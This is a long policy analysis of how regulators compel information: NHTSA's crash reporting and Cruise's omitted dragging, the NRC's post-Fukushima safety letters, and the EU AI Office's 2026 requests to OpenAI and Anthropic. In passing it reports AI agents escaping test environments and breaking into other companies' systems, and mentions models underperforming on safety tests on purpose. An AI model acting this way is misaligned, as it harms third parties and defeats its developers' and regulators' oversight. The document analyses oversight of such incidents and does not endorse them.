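On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

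Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA within a day and update the report within ten days. Neither the report nor the update mentioned the dragging, although the car's cameras had recorded it and more than 100 employees knew about it by the next morning, when the company began briefing officials.

At those briefings Cruise tried to show the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company later hired, found that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. It also found that Cruise's staff had decided to rely on the video and never mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, but did not find that the employees had intended to mislead them.

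California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only footage that ended when the car first stopped. It learned of the dragging from another government agency, obtained the full video on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The suspension made the omission public. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software.

The penalties came later and were small for a subsidiary of General Motors:

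- In June 2024 California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, approved a settlement of $112,500 for withholding information.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports, about 1 percent of the order's current maximum. It also accepted at least two years of closer supervision, including reports on its fleet and the miles it drove, the figures missing from the standing order.
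- In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it complied for three years.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. Its chief executive resigned, it laid off about a quarter of its staff, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The standing order was only partly responsible, since California acted under its own powers. But because the order required Cruise to submit a written account soon after the crash, federal officials could compare that account with the video. Without it, they would have had to argue about what someone had said on a video call with a poor connection.

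### Applying the model to AI developers

The order's most useful feature for AI is a reporting trigger that requires little judgement. NHTSA says it kept the definition of a crash broad and objective so that companies would not have to decide subjectively what counts. An AI order could, for example, require a report whenever a model runs code on a computer system, or submits information to one, without the owner's agreement. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face and the 20 visa applications, but not a user tricking a chatbot into swearing. It would apply to unreleased models, just as NHTSA's order applies to prototypes on public roads, because outsiders bear the risk in both cases.

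Other kinds of misbehaviour involve no event as clear as a collision. A model may deliberately do badly on a safety test, or give a user slightly worse advice than it could, and developers often disagree about whether this happened. A blocked attempt to escape from a test environment is easier to identify, but it resembles a near miss, and NHTSA refused to require reports of near misses in 2026 because of the extra work. That choice makes sense for cars, because regulators can learn from thousands of actual crashes a year, but it would be a poor one for AI, where regulators would much rather learn of a blocked attempt than wait for one that succeeds.

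Detecting incidents is a bigger problem. A car crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle, and often a police report, an insurance claim or an injured person who complains, so NHTSA has some chance of noticing a missing report. If a model misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, the only evidence may be in logs that nobody has read. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing its past evaluation runs. If the duty to report began only when a developer had notice of an incident, a developer that never reviewed its runs would have nothing to report.

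A regulator could close that gap by requiring developers to keep logs and search them, but it would then be telling them how to monitor their models. NHTSA's order is easier to defend as an investigation because it imposes no such requirement. An AI agency that wanted equally complete reports would have a stronger reason to use formal rule-making from the start.

It should also ask for the total number of runs. NHTSA's experience with mileage suggests that this is easier to include at the start than to add later. Without the total, the developer that searches hardest for problems will appear to have the worst models, much as Tesla dominated the early crash figures because it had better data. Publication needs more caution than it does for cars, because the details of a model's escape won't already be public in a police report.

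## Safety letters to nuclear plant operators

NHTSA's crash order mostly collects facts, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, can also make a plant's operator answer safety questions under oath, including questions that take years of engineering to answer. Its regulations distinguish requesting information from ordering changes to a plant, and they do so more explicitly than the statutes behind the FTC's study orders or NHTSA's crash order. The NRC must justify most questions by their possible importance to safety, and it generally has to pass a stricter test before it orders a change.

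### The power and its justification

Under section 50.54(f) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, every operating licence for a power reactor includes a condition that the operator must submit written statements, under oath or affirmation, whenever the NRC requests them, so that the agency can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The duty lasts until the licence expires.

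Before sending a request, the NRC must write down its reasons and make sure that the issue's possible safety significance justifies the burden on the recipients. When the request supports an evaluation by NRC staff, the agency's Executive Director for Operations or a delegate must approve the justification first. The NRC's Committee to Review Generic Requirements, a group of senior managers, also examines demands that affect many plants at once. The agency set up the committee in 1981, when operators faced a surge of new demands after the Three Mile Island accident.

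The NRC does not have to justify a request in writing if it only wants to verify that a plant complies with its current licensing basis, the terms on which it may operate. For example, it can ask whether a flood wall is as high as the licence requires without giving reasons, but if it asks whether that height is enough, it has to explain why the answer justifies the work of providing it.

This is a higher standard than the one in *Morton Salt*, which let the FTC demand reports out of mere curiosity. In a statement on its information requests, the NRC said that staff will identify a potential health, safety or environmental problem before they ask. But a potential problem is not hard to find in a nuclear plant, and section 50.54(f) gives operators no express right to refuse because they think the NRC's reasons are weak.

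The NRC has kept the test in its newest regulations. In March 2026 it issued Part 53, an optional framework for licensing commercial plants, and *§ 53.1580 Information requests* repeats the older wording almost exactly (Code of Federal Regulations, 2026). The older wording may since have changed, because President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations in May 2025 (NRC, 2026) and officials said they were on target to finish by 23 November 2026 (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026).

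### The backfit rule

A different rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, applies when the NRC wants an operator to do something new. It defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment or design, or to the procedures or organisation needed to run it, that results from a new NRC rule or a new interpretation of an old one. The agency must normally show that the change would substantially increase the protection of public health and safety or of national security, and that this justifies the cost at that plant. It must also consider the cost of shutting the plant down for the work, employees' potential radiation exposure, and whether the change would make the plant more complicated to operate.

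The NRC can skip that analysis in three situations:

- the change brings a plant into compliance with its licence, the agency's rules or the operator's own written commitments;
- the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public;
- the agency is defining or redefining what level of protection counts as adequate.

The NRC must document why an exception applies, although in an emergency it can do so afterwards. If a change is necessary for adequate protection, the agency must order it regardless of cost. The D.C. Circuit threw out an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it appeared to let the NRC consider costs in such cases.

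A request for information is not a backfit, because writing a report does not change the plant. The NRC's backfitting guidelines pair section 50.54(f), which sets out how to justify information requests, with section 50.109, which sets out how to justify plant changes. If the agency concludes from the answers that plants need a new safeguard, it must justify that safeguard separately under section 50.109.

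### The letter of 12 March 2012

The NRC's largest test of this system followed the Fukushima accident. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami that probably exceeded 14 metres disabled most of the electrical power at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. In July, an NRC task force concluded that American plants posed no imminent risk, but made 12 recommendations. The agency had licensed the plants over several decades using different assumptions about earthquakes and floods, and had never updated all of those assumptions.

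A year and a day after the earthquake, the NRC sent its *Request for Information Pursuant to Title 10* (2012) to every operator of a power reactor and to holders of construction permits. Congress had given the NRC more specific backing in December 2011, with a law requiring it to make operators re-evaluate external hazards against current standards and update each reactor's design basis "if necessary". The design basis is the set of conditions, such as a flood of a certain height, that a plant's safety equipment must withstand.

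For earthquakes, the NRC screened plants in stages. Each operator first had to use present-day methods to calculate how strongly the ground at its site might shake, then compare the result with the earthquake the plant was designed to survive. If the design covered the new estimate, the operator could usually stop there. If not, it had to describe any interim measures and, where the NRC thought it necessary, assess which equipment would fail and how likely that was to damage the reactor core. It also had to consider whether an earthquake could drain the spent fuel pool.

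The request for flood information followed the same two stages. Operators also had to carry out "walkdowns", in which staff inspect the plant for degraded or defective protection. The NRC estimated the work for each reactor as follows.

| Work | Estimated hours |
|---|---|
| Recalculate the earthquake hazard | 1,700 |
| Assess the risk from earthquakes | 3,500 |
| Recalculate the flood hazard | 1,300 |
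| Assess the plant's response to floods | 2,700 |
| Inspect earthquake protection | 2,000 |
| Inspect flood protection | 2,000 |
| Review emergency communications and staffing | 100 |
| Total | 13,300 |

The NRC (2012) estimated that responding to its safety letter would take 1,383,200 hours for 104 reactors, or an average of 13,300 hours each. That is more than six years of work for one person, and about 40 times the hours the Commerce Department expected each AI company to spend on its proposed reports in a year. At an assumed $150 an hour, the cost is about $2 million a reactor. The estimate allows for a risk assessment at every reactor, but some turned out not to need one.

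Plants in the central and eastern United States had 18 months to submit their earthquake calculations. Western plants had three years because they had to develop their own models of local faults. Operators that needed a risk assessment then had another three or four years, depending on its priority. The NRC hoped to have enough information to decide about most plants within five years and about all of them within seven.

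Because the letter went to more than 100 recipients, the NRC needed clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. It obtained expedited approval from the White House budget office and printed the control number in the letter. The industry had already tried to limit the work. In January 2012 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the operators' trade association, asked the NRC to phase its requests. It also asked for questions "properly scoped and justified by safety significance" (ENEWSPF, *NEI Asks NRC for Phased US Industry Response to Fukushima Lessons*, 2012), which was in effect the NRC's own test.

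On the same day, the NRC also issued binding orders. One required every plant to be able to cool its reactor core and spent fuel indefinitely without its permanently installed AC power sources. Another required reliable instruments to show the water level in spent-fuel pools, and a third concerned vents at certain types of reactor. According to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), staff had recommended orders where all plants needed an improvement, and requests for information where the need depended on the site. For example, a pump that works without mains power is useful at any plant, but the NRC could not sensibly tell a plant how high to build a flood wall before someone had calculated how high floodwater could reach there.

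### Whether the letter imposed a requirement

The NRC stated in the letter that the evaluations "do not revise the design basis of the plant". Formally, that was right. An operator did not breach its licence if it found a larger flood hazard than its wall was built for. To make the operator raise the wall, the NRC would have had to take and justify further action.

The letter also left operators some freedom over how to answer. It "required" them to respond but only "requested" that they perform the re-evaluation, and they could propose another method or timetable if they justified it. In practice, few operators would have wanted to tell the agency that controls their licence that they had decided not to calculate their earthquake risk. The NRC also described an acceptable method in great detail, saying, for instance, that operators should generally run at least 60 analyses of how soil at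 the site would amplify shaking.

The letter required operators to find out how large the hazards were, but not to do anything about them. Operators had to produce new facts and analysis, the most demanding kinds of request short of continuing reports, and the cost could exceed that of many ordinary regulations. The NRC nonetheless told the budget office that it would collect the information only once, according to its renewal notice, NRC (2012). Although the collection lasted seven years, it differed from a standing order because operators could finish it.

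Some questions did push operators towards physical changes. The NRC asked what they had done or planned to do about a hazard that exceeded the design basis, even before they had completed the risk assessment. An operator could answer "nothing", but only under oath and normally in public. Operators also had to correct any defects they found during the walkdowns, though this was less of an imposition because their licences already required working flood protection.

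An earlier request shows how strong this influence can be. In 1991 the NRC asked operators to look for weaknesses that earthquakes, fires, floods and other external events could expose. One of its stated aims was to reduce the risk of core damage through changes to hardware and procedures. Seventy percent of plants proposed improvements after their earthquake analyses. But almost all of them reported no earthquake "vulnerabilities", a word operators used in very different ways, and most never told the NRC that they had completed the improvements. The NRC defined the word in its 2012 letter. An AI regulator asking about "incidents" or "dangerous capabilities" should also define its terms, which takes little effort.

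The burden test was fairly easy to pass. In its written justification, the NRC noted that knowledge of natural hazards had improved since it licensed many plants, and that Fukushima had shown what could happen when protection failed. It also warned of "cliff-edge" effects, in which a slightly higher flood suddenly disables much more equipment. These are good reasons, but the agency did not put a value on the expected benefit and compare it with the 13,300 hours of work, and Section 50.54(f) did not require it to. The test usefully requires officials to think about why they are asking and to tell the recipient, but it is much weaker than the cost comparison for a backfit.

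### The rule of 2019

The orders and the letter were supposed to lead to a permanent regulation on extreme events. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners disagree on final rulemaking in response to Fukushima accident* (2019), NRC staff had proposed requiring operators to consider the effects of the re-evaluated hazards. Plants would have had to protect their new emergency generators, pumps and hoses against the earthquakes and floods that operators had calculated in response to the letter.

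On 24 January 2019 the commissioners approved a final rule without that requirement. The vote was 3–2, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. The rule made the orders on emergency cooling and pool instruments generally applicable, but dropped proposed requirements on staffing, communications, and drills and exercises. Because plants had already done most of the work under the orders, the NRC estimated the extra cost at about $110,000 per site. On these estimates, answering the questions cost operators many times more than the extra work needed to comply with the rule.

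The majority relied on the backfit rule to leave out staffing, communications and drills. Vietti-Cook (2019), the Commission's secretary, recorded their reasoning in *Staff Requirements*. The commissioners decided that the adequate-protection exception did not apply, because the orders already gave adequate protection, and that the compliance exception did not apply either. Under the ordinary test, they saw no basis for concluding that these requirements would substantially increase safety. For the re-evaluated hazards, they reasoned instead that the NRC could still use the 50.54(f) process to decide plant by plant whether to change a licence.

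Commissioner Jeff Baran, who voted against the rule with Stephen Burns, called it a "complete U-turn" in a letter to two senators that the NRC (2019) posted online. He wrote that the Commission had repeatedly and unanimously found such standards necessary for adequate protection, and that no public comment on the proposal had questioned the need to protect the equipment. He also argued that the NRC had never intended changes at individual plants to replace a general rule. Gardner (2019) reported that Chairman Kristine Svinicki, who was in the majority, defended the agency's work since 2011, saying it had brought "tangible safety improvements" to every plant.

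Critics drew much of their evidence from the answers to the letter. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*, about two-thirds of American plants faced flood hazards beyond those they were designed for. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the new estimate for flooding from intense local rain was more than 25 feet higher than the old one. A higher estimate gives the NRC a reason to check a plant, but it does not prove that the plant would fail, since it may have spare margin or temporary barriers.

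Baran had the better argument about the portable equipment. It is meant to work when a disaster has disabled everything else, so there is little point in storing it where the flood would reach it. The majority's approach is easier to defend for permanent changes to a plant, because hazards differ so much between sites, but it depends on the NRC following up each set of answers. The agency was still following up in January 2019. Power Magazine reported that the NRC had told 33 plants to carry out seismic risk assessments, with the last due by December 2019, nearly eight years after the letter.

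Strictly separating questions from requirements protects operators from having their answers turned into obligations without further analysis. But the dispute also shows that this separation can let an agency collect evidence of a problem for years and then cite the continuing inquiry as a reason not to make a rule.

### Operators have a licence to lose

A nuclear operator holds a licence that the NRC can change, suspend or revoke. An American frontier developer needs no licence to train or release a model, so no agency can threaten to withdraw one if the developer's answers are poor. To impose consequences, the FTC would first have to prove a violation or reach a settlement. The government can put other kinds of pressure on developers, but it does not routinely do so in response to a bad answer to a safety question.

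The licence also gives the NRC's questions a clear purpose, because each request must help the agency decide what to do about the licence. Licensing gives the agency a complete list of companies to ask and a standard for checking compliance, since the licensing basis records what each plant has to do. A developer's published safety policy is a poor substitute for a licensing basis, because the developer wrote it and can usually rewrite it.

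A seven-year timetable suits reactors, which can run for 40 years on a first licence and longer if the NRC renews it, but it would not suit AI models.

An AI regulator could still copy the written justification, which does not depend on a licence. It could also copy the screening by asking every developer whether its agents have ever left their test environment, then demanding months of analysis only from those that answer yes.

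## The EU AI Office's requests to model providers

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, question companies that supply AI models. American agencies, by contrast, question AI developers under statutes that Congress passed for other purposes. The Commission has been able to enforce this part of the Act since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office, which supervises model providers, sent its first formal requests about three weeks later.

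Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". They must test these models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The risks they must address include AI operating outside meaningful human control, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

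### What the Commission can request

The European Commission's *Article 91* reproduces the article's five paragraphs as they stood in July 2026. The first lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or any additional information necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Additional information can include explanations and new compilations of facts, so a provider can't refuse just because no suitable document exists. But the question must help the Commission check compliance with a duty in the Act, whereas the FTC can study an industry simply to learn about it. The Commission does not need to suspect that the provider has broken that duty.

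Only providers have to answer requests under Article 91. Evaluating other companies' models does not make METR a provider, so the Commission could not use Article 91 to question it about the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC reportedly plans to question METR about the attack under its own powers. Article 91 does not mention new tests, but the Commission has a separate power to examine models, and Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable models to run evaluations and document them.

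Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. This step is optional, so a company cannot object to a request because no dialogue took place. Officials will usually have talked to the company first, however, since the European Commission describes technical dialogues as its first tool of choice and plans to use formal powers where they are not enough.

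A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, and it can ask the Commission to send a request. The panel has to substantiate its case, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. The Commission still decides whether to send anything. These requests could go further than ordinary ones because the panel's tasks include warning the office about systemic risks, and a new danger can arise without any provider breaking a rule. (For those tasks, Article 91 refers to a paragraph that actually sets out the experts' qualifications, apparently through a drafting error.)

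Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 sets no minimum time for answering. The Commission does not have to justify the burden of a request in writing, as the NRC must when it questions nuclear operators. A provider could, however, argue that an excessive question is not "necessary". The provider "shall supply" the information and may have its lawyers answer for it, but it remains fully responsible for what they write.

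### The powers behind a request

If an answer is poor, the Commission can do more than ask again.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To assess compliance, or at the scientific panel's request | Obtain documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks | Test the model, if necessary through independent experts |
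| Measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate", with an extra condition for mitigation measures | Require compliance or mitigation; restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | After finding an intentional or negligent breach and hearing the provider | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks without sending any questions first, although it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can request access through an API, the software connection that customers use, or by other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* allows this access to include the model's weights, the servers that host it and everything the provider's own employees can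 reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

The AI Act distinguishes a demand for reports from a demand for the product itself, as Justice Jackson did in *Morton Salt*, but it lets the Commission make both. The Commission must adopt a formal decision specifying the technical means and the time limit before it can access a model.

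Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it, so alarming answers to a questionnaire are not enough. Article 93 does not attach the same condition to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, even though these steps are more drastic. A provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission may then make them binding and close the matter.

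The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for ignoring a question as for breaking a safety duty. For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $10,000 under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. A fine for one missing answer would presumably be far smaller, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but does not expressly authorise them, so it is doubtful that the Commission can fine a provider by the day until it answers.

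The implementing regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), an online edition of the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The regulation lets the Commission send requests and evaluate models before it opens formal proceedings. At that stage, the Commission can also keep a model off the market in urgent cases if it sees an apparent infringement. Providers get at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and they can request an extension of any deadline by giving reasons before it expires.

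The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information about that infringement restarts the period, even if the reply contains nothing useful. The total normally cannot exceed ten years.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission already knew about the summer's incidents when its powers took effect. On 31 July its officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials left open whether they would follow up more formally.

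The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he had probably seen the letters. An article on the legal site Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that is too late. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

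The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they secured their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor AI could steal a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen said that not every provider received these questions, because officials had already been in close contact with some of them.

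The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. It sent the requests 22 days after its powers took effect. An American agency that put the same questions to 30 companies would normally need Paperwork Reduction Act clearance, which takes months.

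The security questions were about companies' general practices, so the answers could show how a developer planned to contain its models, but not necessarily what had happened when containment failed.

For more than six weeks the Commission named no recipients. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). At a summit in Dublin that month, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring.

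Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which linked these requests to the two companies' incidents. According to that account, the AI Office sent them because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But the three subjects match the August questions, so Virkkunen may have been describing those questions. Some outlets reported that the Commission had opened an investigation, which was premature because it can send requests without opening formal proceedings.

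### The follow-up to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 November Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*; ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

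On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported instead that the Commission had contacted both companies in October about the incidents. Virkkunen's account is better evidence, because she named the day only three days afterwards. The October contact may have been informal, or Bloomberg's sources may have been thinking of the earlier announcements. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* counts two requests to each company, which fits August and November, and dates their replies to 24 November. If that is right, the companies answered the November questions in 18 days. The FTC allowed 45 days for its study orders, though those were far broader.

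Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, but that the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine. It would not give the Commission new powers to question or evaluate, since it can already use all of them.

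They would also risk a dispute with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission can point out that it has questioned Chinese companies too, but Virkkunen named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the November questions. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google had disclosed in September that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test. If the Commission did not send Google the same questions, it will need a good explanation.

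### Whether a "simple" request requires an answer

According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled its August letter "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline a simple request but must answer one made by formal decision. A provider could therefore conclude that it was free to ignore the letter.

Article 91 of the AI Act requires the Commission to warn providers about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not about fines for not answering. Euractiv reported that the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer, and that the company risks a fine only after that.

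Other parts of the Act suggest that a simple request is binding. Providers "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 expressly allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request. Neither article distinguishes between simple requests and decisions or requires a second letter.

The Act does distinguish between simple requests and requests by decision for some AI systems, the products that companies build on models. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can send simple requests about these systems under Article 75, and companies need not answer. If they do answer, the Commission can fine them for an incorrect or misleading reply, but it can fine them for an incomplete one only if it requested the information by decision. This makes sense because a company would otherwise be safer ignoring a simple request than giving a partial answer. Under Article 91, the Commission can fine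 a model provider for an incomplete answer, so requests under that article resemble binding requests made by decision.

A provider therefore probably has to answer an Article 91 request whatever its title. The Commission is less likely to be able to fine a provider for ignoring the first letter, because it would have to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that understood "simple" in its usual sense would have a decent excuse, especially if the letter did not mention a duty to reply. A second letter could remove that excuse, which may be why Euractiv described two steps. The security questions have not tested this, since Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had replied.

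### Models that are still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that the AI Act does not cover what happened during their tests. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, which marks the July 2026 amendments in the Act's text). The European Commission has described the scope in the same terms.

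The Act also exempts some research. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) describes two exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 97, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the Act, excludes models that a company uses before release solely for research, development and prototyping. As adopted in 2024, Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

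A Commission official responded to this objection in October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Some legal experts disagreed, arguing that the Act covers only models already on the market.

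The official's answer is hard to reconcile with the text. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others in the course of business. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers may do a lot of harm there, but nobody has supplied the model to that company. The Commission might call the escape a test in real-world conditions, though that phrase more naturally describes a trial that a company plans.

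The answer would also limit the Commission too much. If the rules did not apply during the test, OpenAI did not break them by failing to isolate its agents, because that failure came before the escape. The Commission could then examine only what the company did afterwards, such as how quickly it reported the incident. It would also need to show an effect on the EU market, which may be why it asked which incidents had happened in Europe.

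Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI already has models on the market, so on this view it had to manage the risks of its tests before anything escaped. Virkkunen has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. At least one duty clearly starts before release, since a provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models.

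Lawyers for the companies would reply that Article 55 applies only to models that meet the Act's definition, and that recital 97 excludes unreleased models from that definition. A recital cannot override an article, but this one supports the exclusion of testing in Article 2(8). A safety test before release looks like ordinary development, so the exclusion fits it well. It may not cover all of Anthropic's incidents, because Mythos 5 had customers by June. The Commission would need to establish whether Anthropic tested that model before or after releasing it, and whether it was on sale in the EU at the time.

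Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three break-ins. The companies could therefore argue that it cannot fine them for anything they did before that date. The Commission might instead rely on later failures, such as a company leaving a known weakness in its test environment uncorrected.

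Even if the companies are right about fines, the Commission can probably still ask about the tests. Recital 97 preserves the duty to comply once a model reaches the market, and by then the provider of a model with systemic risk must have evaluated it and documented the results. Questions about how a developer contained its agents would help the Commission judge that documentation. Both companies answered the November questions, and they may see little advantage in disputing scope while they are still negotiating with the AI Office about their safety practices.

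### Checking the answers

In Lisbon, Virkkunen admitted that the Commission did not have a complete picture of the incidents. It had received reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. Her remarks do not prove that either company broke its duty to report, because they also covered other developers and because OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed officials about the best-known incidents before announcing them.

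A developer can report only the incidents it has found. The Commission can fine a company for a negligently incomplete answer, which gives companies some reason to search their logs, but before imposing a fine it would have to find out what the company had missed. It could judge the answers better if it also asked how each company had chosen which evaluation runs to review.

In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, the organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, they called for the EU to have the powers and capacity to verify providers' claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. They also urged the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary,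 fines and removal from the market.

To check evaluation results, the AI Office probably needs staff more than legal powers, since Article 92 already lets it repeat a provider's safety test and compare the results. The office added 38 staff in the summer, according to Financial Express, but they have to supervise companies of all sizes. An evaluation can establish only what a model is capable of, not what it did on a particular day in July. To find out what it did, the Commission needs the developer's logs, and it depends on the developer to hand over all of them.

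Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for compulsory interviews or for visits to a company's premises, where inspectors could look for missing records. Mondaq describes such powers only for certain AI systems, under Article 75a. These include systems that a provider builds on its own model, so an inspection of ChatGPT, for example, might reveal information about its underlying model. The Commission would find it harder to justify searching for records of an internal test if no product used the model.

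Employees may be a better source. The Commission has launched a tool that lets them report suspected violations confidentially. Many of Cruise's employees knew about the dragging that the company left out of its crash reports. Similarly, several engineers will probably know about any large escape by AI agents if someone has read the logs.

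## How European courts limit information requests

EU courts have reviewed the Commission's questions to companies in competition cases since the 1980s, under a power worded very similarly to Article 91 of the AI Act. They do not appear to have ruled yet on an Article 91 request, but a court asked to limit the AI Office's requests would probably start from the competition judgments.

That power is now in Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs EU competition investigations and replaced a 1962 regulation. The Commission may ask companies for "all necessary information", either by simple request or by formal decision. In both cases, it can fine a company up to 1% of annual turnover for an incorrect or misleading answer. If it asked by decision, it can also impose that fine for an incomplete answer or no answer, and add a daily penalty until the company answers. The decision must inform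 the company of its right to challenge it in court.

### Facts without a confession

In the 1980s the Commission suspected thermoplastics producers of fixing prices and sharing out sales. It sent questions to Orkem, a French chemicals company, and when Orkem refused to answer, the Commission ordered it to reply. Orkem argued that nobody can be made to give evidence against himself.

In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected a general right to silence for companies because national laws usually gave that right only to people accused of crimes. A company under investigation had to cooperate actively and hand over facts and documents, even if the Commission could use them to prove the company's guilt. But the Court held that the Commission must prove an infringement itself, so it can't force a company to give answers that "might involve an admission"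 of one.

The Court upheld questions to Orkem about the producers' meetings and the capacity in which people had attended. It annulled a question about any concerted measures to support price rises, because Orkem could not answer without admitting that it had joined a price-fixing agreement. It also annulled two questions about the method for allocating sales quotas and checking that producers kept to them.

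This protection is fairly weak, since a company may have to supply all the facts needed to prove its guilt. Human-rights law arguably requires more. In *Funke v France* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, ruled that France had violated a man's rights by fining him to make him produce bank statements. EU courts still apply *Orkem* to companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), an insider-dealing case, the Court of Justice recognised a right to silence for individuals but said that companies had a narrower one.

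### A questionnaire with no clear purpose

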